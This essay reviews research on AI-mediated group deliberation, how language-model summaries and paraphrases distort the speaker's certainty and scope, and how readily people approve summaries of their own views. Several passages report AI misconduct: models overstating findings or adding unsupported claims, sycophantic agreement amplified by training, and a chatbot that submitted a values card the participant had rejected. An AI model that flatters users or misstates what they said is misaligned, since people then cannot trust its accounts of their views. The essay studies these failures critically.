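Tessler and colleagues scored each opinion and statement by how strongly it supported or opposed the proposal, then estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share, probably because the first draft leaned towards the majority and so gave the minority more to object to.

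This is good evidence that the system did not simply ignore dissenters. But the score measures which side a text leans towards, not whether it includes anyone's reasons. For example, a statement about the cooling unit could move towards the third engineer's estimate without mentioning the coolant.

People's opinions also changed. The share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39% in one set of experiments, and views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. In two thirds of the discussions, participants said at the end that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written.

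The process that produces the account also changes the views it describes. This may be a success for a citizens' assembly, but it is a complication when the goal is to record what people thought beforehand. Anyone using such a system with experts should keep the experts' original answers.

Agreement is also a better aim for some questions than for others. A compromise has some value in itself when five people must live under one policy, but it may be wrong when three engineers disagree about whether seals are leaking. The system does not check facts, and all three engineers might support a draft such as "The unit carries some risk and should be watched closely." The most useful step for experts would be the private criticism, where the third engineer could point out that the draft leaves out the coolant.

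### What has happened since

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, members of the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) note that the experiments used groups of up to five, and that seeking approval from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. With 1,000 opinions, it would also be hard to tell whether the system had invented some of them. The system had no special way of ensuring that its drafts covered a range of views, and its predictions might be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. The team suggests letting participants see and correct what the system predicts about them.

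For larger groups, they propose combining views in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the system would then combine the statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect each stage. But if 100 people shared an unusual view and were spread evenly, each table would have only one of them. Their view could disappear from all 100 statements before anyone noticed how many people held it.

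Others question the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what a system optimises already involves a view of what deliberation is for.

In a related experiment, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents joined groups as ordinary members rather than mediators. Under some conditions the groups agreed strongly, but on wording that was more abstract, less informative and drew less on human experience. An outsider might not be able to tell such agreement from a consensus people had reached by themselves.

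Some alternatives keep the disagreement visible. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and software maps the clusters of opinion, and a method by Fish and colleagues that selects several statements so that each sizeable body of opinion gets a proportional share. Both would help with large groups, but a proportional list might leave out the view of one engineer among a thousand, however good her reason.

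Software can also help dissenters speak up, but it can obscure who raised which objection. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an agent that paraphrased a junior member's private objections and posted them to the group. The agent mixed in its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell which objections were the junior member's. This may protect a junior engineer who disagrees with her boss. But anyone who later used the discussion as evidence of what the engineers knew would need a private record of which objections came from her.

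## Science summaries: how paraphrase strengthens a claim

A language model can change what someone said even when it summarises only one account. Scientific papers are a good way to measure this, because researchers word their conclusions carefully and anyone can compare a summary with the original. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries from most of the models contained broader claims than the researchers had made.

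### Three kinds of broad claim

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, along with 100 full medical articles. The models included several versions of GPT and Claude, two of Meta's LLaMA models and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim in the originals and the summaries:

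- Generic claims, which describe a whole category without saying how many of its members they cover. "Parental warmth is protective" is generic, but "parental warmth protected most of the children in the study" is not.
- Claims in the present tense. "The treatment reduced pain" describes one group of patients, while "the treatment reduces pain" suggests that it works for others too.
- Recommendations, such as "doctors should offer the treatment".

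One of the trials tested two different weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving their blood sugar control. That claim leaves out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo.

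The medical abstracts gave the clearest results because only 20 of the 100 originals contained a broad claim. The models could add few broad claims to the general science abstracts, since 88 of them already contained one.

| Model | Medical summaries with a broad claim, out of 100: simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
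| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across all the abstracts, summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to make broad claims. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models. Newer models generally did worse than older ones.

Instructing models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test it. The instruction also didn't specify that changes in scope, such as a change of tense, count as inaccuracies. That could explain why it didn't reduce broad claims, but not why it increased them.

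Experts write the medical research summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* for other experts, and these summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad claims. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high as in the human summaries. The gap might have been smaller if press officers had written the human summaries, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

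These counts describe how a claim is worded, not whether it is true. Some of the broader claims may have been justified, and changing "did not" to "does not" is often harmless. But fidelity should be judged against the original wording, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the researchers concluded. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic claims differently, so readers may not agree on how much such a claim covers.

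### Tests of newer models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether a rewritten sentence sounds more or less certain than the original. In one case, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for something visible on a chest X-ray. A small model, Qwen3, rewrote the sentence as though the disease were the established cause.

The researchers used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. An LLM judge read each pair of sentences, without being told which was the original, and decided which sounded more certain. People agreed only weakly with one another about this (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the judge's ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were.

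The table gives the results for the largest or newest model tested from each of three companies. The models rewrote the scientific findings as news but only paraphrased the radiology sentences.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
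| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three companies have since released newer models, but these results show that the problem persisted after the models in the earlier study. GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain twice as often as more certain, so the problem isn't always exaggeration. In radiology, however, every one of these models erred mainly by overstating certainty.

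Paraphrasing changed the least certain sentences most. Four of the five smaller models that Belem and colleagues tested made between half and three quarters of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain. Repeated paraphrasing overstated more of the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

The remedies are uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, because this greatly reduced broad claims in their study. But Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty. Telling models to preserve certainty helped when combined with two other instructions, bringing increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. However, about 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from the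 originals, so the instructions mostly balanced the errors without eliminating them.

Models also add unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for three kinds of reader. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models' summaries.

### Why tacit knowledge loses more

A hedge in a scientific paper usually indicates how strong the evidence is, and a reader who doubts a summary can look up the data. An expert being interviewed may instead hedge because she can't fully put what she knows into words, and the interview may be the only record of that knowledge.

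The critical decision method keeps experts to single incidents, and the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would undo much of what this achieves. Suppose Darlene, the neonatal nurse, says, "Her skin was slightly mottled, and her heel was still bleeding." A model could summarise this as "Mottled skin and prolonged bleeding indicate sepsis." That is a generic claim in the present tense, which Darlene never made and one incident couldn't support. A new nurse might well treat it as an instruction.

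Exceptions matter for a similar reason. A novice can get the rule from a handbook, but learning when to ignore it may take years. Exceptions are tempting to cut because they make a summary longer and less tidy.

An expert's remark "I can't say why" is useful because it shows where her explanation stops and that someone should watch her work or study her decisions to learn more. If a summary omits the remark or supplies a plausible reason, readers won't know that the real reason is still missing.

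It is somewhat encouraging that models changed radiology sentences less often than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model has seen many general scientific claims in training and may slip into familiar wording, whereas it has no prior information about a particular patient. If that is right, paraphrase should distort accounts of single cases less than general statements. However, the errors in radiology built up over repeated rewrites, and an expert's remark may also be rewritten several times, first in the interviewer's notes, then in a summary of the interview and finally in a report on many interviews.

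### How training can reward agreement

None of the models in these studies was summarising its own user's opinions. When a model does that, a further risk is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes the model less accurate. A sycophantic paraphrase makes the user's view sound surer, more coherent or wiser than what they said.

Part of the cause may lie in training on human approval. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and the language model then learns to write replies that score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when the reward model slightly favours agreement. In an idealised version of this training, the chance of each reply changes as follows:

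new chance ∝ old chance × *e*^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user states something false, and the model originally agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections and *β* is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time. If *β* is 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. A modest preference in the scores can therefore produce a large change in behaviour, but only if the model sometimes agreed with the falsehood before training.

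Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on these questions and fell on the rest. So training on approval can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply scores higher.

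In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined people's choices between replies directly. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance, because a model should agree with people who are right. In three large datasets, the reply that people preferred was usually as agreeable as the alternative. In the dataset with the biggest difference, it was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

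These results weaken the popular explanation that people simply reward flattery. They are still compatible with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, because a weak preference that appears only on some questions can be amplified on those questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before their message increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This could matter for expert interviews, because an AI interviewer may well have the expert's job title and biography. It would be sensible to leave these out when asking a model to summarise the transcript, although the study didn't test summaries.

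### Restating a person's own view

Models often paraphrase what people tell them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analysed six models' replies to people seeking support on Reddit. Between 95% and 100% of each model's replies paraphrased the person, and roughly 90% or more also validated their feelings. The three models in the first part of the study asked questions in only 1% to 11% of their replies. The researchers did not check whether the paraphrases were accurate, and comforting someone is different from recording what they know. But a model that habitually paraphrases and validates in the same reply has many chances to state a claim more strongly than the person did.

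The closest evidence on accuracy comes from a study of editing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to edit only the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

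The researchers compared essays using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The models' edits moved essays much further than the students' own revisions did, but the software also responds to style, so the distances may overstate the change in meaning. The direction of the edits is more revealing. They moved the essays in much the same direction, often towards a neutral or favourable view of the technology, whereas a sycophantic editor would have strengthened whatever each student believed. The models seem to have replaced the students' views with their own habits of writing more than they flattered the students.

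There is little direct evidence of sycophantic paraphrase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues measured agreement with what users said, and Belem and colleagues measured the certainty of someone else's sentences. None of these studies tested whether a model makes a person's own view sound surer or wiser when restating it to them. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same hesitant statement twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and asking for a summary each time. If the summaries of the user's own statement sounded surer, flattery would be the likely reason.

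### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Earlier versions also said that a model should help users, not flatter them or agree with them all the time. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

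In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to flatter people, to avoid even white lies, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

These rules would discourage a model from calling an expert's answer "beautifully articulated". They are less helpful for summaries because they mostly concern the model's own claims. A summary reports someone else's claims, so a model could be honest about its own uncertainty and still leave out the expert's. A rule for summaries would have to require the model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty. Even then, the results from Belem and colleagues suggest that an instruction would not be enough.

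### One answer summarised three ways

Suppose an interviewer asks the pear grower how she decided when to start picking last year. She answers:

> I mostly go by firmness. I test a few from the shady side. If it's been hot I'll go early, even when they're still hard, but I leave the old trees by the road, and I couldn't tell you why.

A sycophantic paraphrase might read:

The grower decides when to harvest by carefully testing firmness and reading the weather, which she does well. She instinctively adjusts for her older trees.

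She would probably enjoy reading this. But it makes a few habits sound like a system, and it hides the conflict between firmness and heat. It also gives her a reason for leaving the old trees, though she had just said she didn't have one.

A plain summary is much better:

> The grower goes mainly by firmness, which she tests on fruit from the shady side. In hot weather she picks earlier, except from the old trees by the road.

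This keeps "mostly" and the exception, but it turns an answer about last year into a general rule and leaves out that she cannot explain the exception. A farmhand might assume she has a good reason, or that any old tree should be left.

The third version labels each sentence:

Asked how she decided when to start picking last year, the expert said, "Firmness, mostly. I test a few from the shady side." She also said, "If it's been hot I'll go early, even when they're still hard." Heat seems to outweigh firmness when the two conflict, but this is an inference, and she did not say how hot it has to be or for how long. She leaves the old trees by the road even after hot weather, and "couldn't tell you why".

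This is longer and less pleasant to read, but readers can tell from each label what to do next. Software can check that the quotations match the transcript word for word. The grower can say whether the inference is right, and her harvest diary can show whether it fits earlier seasons. Someone could visit the old trees with her and ask what she sees.

A sentence labeled "quoted" is something the expert said, but it may still be wrong about how she decides. A model can also choose quotations that give a misleading impression, or present its own guess as something the expert left unexplained. Including the question at least lets readers see what she was answering.

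### Checking a summary against the transcript

People can't compare every sentence of thousands of summaries with the transcripts, so researchers often use software. One method, natural language inference, uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Williams scored the clinical-trial summaries this way. Another method is to ask an LLM judge for an overall verdict or for answers to a checklist of questions such as "Does the summary contain anything the speaker did not say?"

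*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge on 146 summaries of 38 conversations and meetings. People had already marked each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. When asked for an overall verdict, the judge accepted 91% of the consistent summaries and caught 76% of the inconsistent ones. With a checklist of ten questions, it caught 84% of the inconsistent summaries but accepted only 77% of the consistent ones.

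Suppose a company has 200 interview summaries, of which 20 are unfaithful. At its error rates for overall verdicts, the judge would flag about 15 of the 20, along with 16 of the 180 faithful ones. This would spare people a lot of reading, but the judge would miss about five unfaithful summaries, and about half of those it flagged would be faithful.

The content of the checklist mattered far more than the choice of judge. In a separate task, models judged security reports on simulated computer systems. Without a checklist, Sonnet accepted every report that had missed an important finding, because nobody had asked it to look for omissions. When other models revised a checklist that included a question about omissions, they deleted the question as too vague. A checklist for interviews should therefore include a specific question about whether the summary keeps the expert's hedges, exceptions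 and admissions of ignorance, and a person should approve any changes to the checklist.

Automatic checks are also less reliable in some languages than in others. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested automatic judges of faithfulness in several languages other than English. Their best method averaged 82% accuracy on answers to questions and 75% on news summaries, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on the news summaries ranged from 65% in Amharic to 86% in Spanish.

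Better judges could reduce all these errors, but they would still be comparing one text with another. Suppose the interviewer asks the grower, "Firmness matters more to you than seed colour, doesn't it?" and she replies, "I suppose so." The summary says that she considers firmness somewhat more important than seed colour. A perfect judge would pass it because it matches the transcript, even though the leading question had already distorted her answer. Similarly, the robbery witnesses came to believe false details after talking to the agreeing chatbot, and an accurate summary of what they then told the researchers would include those details.

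Giving the judge the interviewer's questions as well as the answers helps a little. Software could flag every idea that the interviewer mentioned first, such as the "stress test" in the simulated SparkMe interview, and an LLM judge could mark leading questions. Readers would then know which answers to distrust, but not what the grower would have said to a neutral question. A transcript also can't show that she misremembered last autumn. Finding these errors requires outside evidence, such as her harvest records or her reaction to the summary, though her approval has weaknesses too.

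## The moral graph: asking people to approve a summary of their views

An expert who reads a summary of her views may notice errors that a comparison with the transcript would miss, because she knows what she meant. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a chatbot that asked 500 Americans what they pay attention to in hard choices and wrote each person a short summary card to accept or revise. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. This is weaker evidence that the cards were accurate if people readily approve descriptions of themselves.

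### How the interview produced a card

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a project to find values that people with different politics could all endorse, and to use them in training AI models. OpenAI gave the researchers a grant for the project.

Words like "honesty" were too vague for this purpose, because two people who both value honesty may look for different things when deciding what to say. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore defined a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, leaving out purely practical ones. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open, which is purely practical, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects what the person cares about.

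The participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The process then ran as follows:

1. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider when answering.
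2. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked what the participant attends to in similar choices. If the participant gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. If they had no answer, it could ask for a story from their own life, or about someone they admired.
3. GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant could ask for changes until satisfied.
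4. The participant read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

The votes on these stories produced the moral graph, a map of 85 values with arrows pointing to the values most voters considered wiser in a given context. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got far enough to have a card.

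The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages. A value gains more from beating one that has beaten others. Women who had considered an abortion expressed one value most often. As more people took part, that value rose in this ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that PageRank could keep the views of a few people with direct experience from being lost in a large group, though it is only one example. GPT-4 had written every story to make the change sound like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway the vote.

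In 2024 the team was training a model on a larger moral graph. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a small, now complete project to train an open model on synthetic data. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using "thick models of value" to align institutions as well as AI.

### How close this comes to tacit knowledge

The list on a values card resembles the cues researchers collected from neonatal nurses. In both kinds of interview, the interviewer asks what a person notices and can ask about a real event when general questions fail. Klingefjord and colleagues observe that people are not used to describing their values this way and usually offer goals, rules or slogans instead, much as the nurses first offered "intuition".

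But the nurses' interviews each covered real incidents in detail, while the chatbot often asked about choices in general. It also asked what people pay attention to, whereas Polanyi described tacit knowledge as what people rely on without paying attention to it. The chatbot probably helped people more with things they had never put into words than with things they couldn't put into words.

### One approved card

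The paper includes a complete conversation with a Christian participant, who began by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she said she had once thought she was pregnant while at college and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered being scared and worried, and said she now thinks about how others would feel.

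The chatbot then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned. It left out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings.

She approved the card on condition that it applied only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was about her own conversations and asked whether she would accept it as it was. She said no. It asked again, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card unchanged.

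Her rule had an exclusion that is missing from the card, which is the error that *KUPAS MASTER* defines. A simple count of approvals would still include her. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it got past a slogan to something more personal. That is fair, but the card misstates what she wanted. One transcript cannot show how often this happened.

Some participants approved a card that GPT-4 had written for someone else. If the software classified a new card as expressing the same value as an existing one, it showed the participant the existing card. When the researchers later asked about these matches, 95% of people said the shared card represented them well. They may have had the same values, or people may approve any card that is close to their own values. Showing each person a card that the software classified as similar but different would help to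 separate these explanations.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people may approve summaries of their views too easily. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), a researcher showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researcher then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the researcher used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

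*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% after the experiment. Some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people's reasons for choices they hadn't made did not differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion from their reasons for choices they had made. An expert's fluent defence of a summary is therefore weak evidence that she held the view before she read the summary.

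In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with each of 12 statements. A slip of paper then came away from the form, reversing two statements but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor everyone's e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should. The researcher had the person read the statement aloud, summed up the apparent opinion ("so you do agree that...") and asked for an explanation.

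This is close to what an interviewer does when reading back a summary. People noticed about 41% of the reversals immediately and said afterwards that they had noticed a few more. But 69% of people accepted at least one of the two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but even those who gave the most extreme ratings missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people noticed more reversals in statements about current controversies than in statements of abstract principles. Involvement in the specific subject may therefore help people notice reversals more than confidence does, which is encouraging for experts.

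Later studies suggest that people sometimes sense a change without objecting to it. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey during an election campaign, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Argentina but, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no effect on how people intended to vote. People were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not detected the change. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people's pupils and behaviour also showed signs of changes they had not reported noticing. An interviewer could therefore ask how sure the expert is of each sentence in a summary, since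 a low rating might reveal a problem that a yes-or-no question would miss.

Accepting a false answer can also affect memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered some of people's questionnaire answers and later tested their memory with a second questionnaire. Where people had accepted an alteration, 68% of their later answers had moved towards it, while they changed only 19% of the answers that the researchers had left alone. An expert who wrongly approves a summary may therefore repeat its error in her next interview, which will seem to confirm the summary.

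People may be especially likely to accept an error about themselves if it flatters them. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback on their own survey answers led US voters to see themselves as more open to competing candidates. The researchers note that this feedback was positive and that they might have got a different result by calling people "wishy-washy". People could likewise approve a sycophantic paraphrase that misstates their views.

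None of these experiments tested professionals on judgements in their own field. A nurse would almost certainly notice a summary that recommended the opposite of what she does. The participants also had good reason to trust the altered forms because they had just filled them in themselves, whereas an expert knows that someone else wrote the summary.

On the other hand, a summary is more likely to drop a "mostly" than to reverse an opinion, and a small change is probably harder to spot. An expert would find claims about her tacit knowledge even harder to check, for the same reason that leading questions about it are hard to resist.

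### How often people correct what they are shown

Qualitative researchers often ask participants to check a record or summary of what they said, which is called member checking. Participants seldom ask for important changes. *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors* describes sending 33 older people a summary after each of three interviews. Only one person felt misinterpreted, on one occasion. In *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms*, 18 of 20 teachers and teacher educators approved their transcripts without changes, and the other two corrected minor wording. Twelve of the 20 also reviewed summaries of the study's themes. Four added context, but no theme needed substantial revision.

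The correction rate may have been low because these summaries were good. They came from people who had studied the interviews closely, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often experts would need to correct a language model. The rate would also be low if the people asked to approve the summaries did not read them carefully or did not like to object.

For *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) interviewed 51 senior people in Canadian health care, including clinical experts, and e-mailed each a full transcript. Only 22 replied, 16 of them with changes. Some interviewees said they had not read the transcript carefully because it was too long or awkward. Participation was lower still in *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, where 7 of 31 participants accepted an invitation to check their transcripts.

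In the study by Hagens and colleagues, the 16 people who changed their transcripts mostly tidied the language, which they did in 204 places. They also corrected or completed 56 details, added 43 statements and removed 39. Two people added substantial new insights, and two removed particularly important or controversial remarks. Most of the revised transcripts no longer matched what people had said, although some probably gave a more accurate account of what they knew.

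A correction can therefore bring the text closer to what an expert believes but further from what she said, and she may delete a true remark only because it was too candid. Keeping both versions, if she agrees, would show what she changed. Hagens and colleagues left the deleted statements out of their analysis because participants had a right to withdraw them.

Reluctance to object is harder to measure. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, a study of when clinical staff speak up at work, sent all 17 participants a brief summary of how the researchers understood their accounts. Nobody asked for a change, but the researchers did not take this as agreement. That was wise, because people who hesitate to contradict a senior colleague may also hesitate to contradict a researcher.

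People may contribute more when they are asked to do more than approve a summary. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, six participants worked through the analysis with the researchers, using coloured markers and card to map how ideas connected. This led the researchers to revise concepts that did not fit the participants' experience. The study had no comparison group, so a written summary might have prompted the same revisions.

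### A conspiracy belief in one sentence

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to approve a summary for a different purpose. They were studying how conversations with AI models weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and needed a statement each person could rate before and after the conversation.

Participants described a theory they found convincing and, in most versions of the experiment, the evidence for it. A language model condensed this into a single statement. Participants then rated their confidence in the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and answered yes or no to "Did the AI accurately summarize your perspective?"

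In the first experiment, 5.6% of people said the usual kind of statement was inaccurate, compared with 3.6% when the model wrote the statement before people had described their evidence. This difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 88 of the 1,017 people still eligible at that stage (about 9%) rejected the statement, and the researchers excluded them.

These figures may understate how often the model got a belief wrong, because the researchers also excluded anyone who rated the statement below 50, and some of those people may have rated it low because they didn't believe it. Still, most people seem to accept a one-sentence summary of something they have just written. Most experts would face a harder test, since these participants had their own words fresh in mind and only one sentence to check.

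The confidence rating measures how sure people are of a statement, which their approval alone does not show. People who remained in the experiments rated their statements at about 81 on average before the conversation, so many of them accepted the wording as theirs without being certain that it was true. A report that recorded only their approval would have made them sound surer than they were. Similarly, an interviewer could ask the pear grower to rate how often each sentence of a summary holds, and restore "mostly" where the paraphrase had left it out.

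### Making approval harder to give

An interviewer could ask for corrections before asking for approval, beginning with "What does this get wrong or leave out?" This wording implies that there are faults, which makes them less awkward to mention, but it is slightly leading, so some people might invent a fault to be helpful. The moral graph chatbot first asked whether the card was accurate and, if not, what the participant would change. Groups using the Habermas Machine usually preferred a statement revised after their criticism, but none of these studies tested with individual experts whether it is better to ask for corrections or approval first.

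Another approach is to mix the real summary with altered ones, much as researchers have asked people to pick out their own decision rule from several. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested a version of this with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion over several weeks. A language model answered five questions as each participant in four ways, using the person's chats, a survey of their values, random values, or its estimate of the opposite of their values. Participants rated how much each answer was like them without knowing what it was based on.

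On a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), answers based on the chats averaged 77, those based on the survey 73, those based on random values 51 and those based on opposite values 35. People could clearly tell the difference, but the random answers still scored near the middle of the scale, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit many people. A person's rating of a summary therefore means little until we know how they rate one that is not about them.

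Yun and colleagues also had the model fill in the values survey for each person, using only the chats. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 people preferred the chart of their own survey answers to the model's. The other five were not necessarily wrong, and one of them realised she had misread some of the survey questions.

The participants then read the model's reasons. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it in the chats. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had inferred indifference from his silence, and its explanation then persuaded him that the inference was right. It would be safer to show people the reasons only after they have recorded their own judgement.

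Opposite and random versions are fairly easy to reject, so a test for experts should use smaller changes. The grower could see one summary that keeps her exception for the old trees by the road, one that leaves it out, and one in which she waits for firm fruit to soften even in hot weather. If she approves all three, we learn very little from her approval of the real one. As with leading questions, the interviewer should warn her beforehand and point out the errors afterwards. None of these studies tested changes this small.

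Waiting a few days might also help, because the expert would have time to forget the interviewer's phrases. In *Patients' expectations and experiences of stem cell therapy*, the researchers read a summary back to each of 30 patients at the end of the interview and invited them to review another summary seven to ten days later. None asked for a repeat interview. The study had no group that reviewed a summary only once, so it doesn't show whether the delay made a difference. A delay could even make matters worse if the expert forgets her reasons and relies on the summary for them.

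The delay is more useful if the expert then has to produce something new. In a study described in *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people played a role-playing game and, a few days later, answered ten yes-or-no questions about privacy. The researchers compared these answers with a language model's predictions based on the game. Participants were not asked to judge a description of themselves, so they could not make the model look accurate just by agreeing with it.

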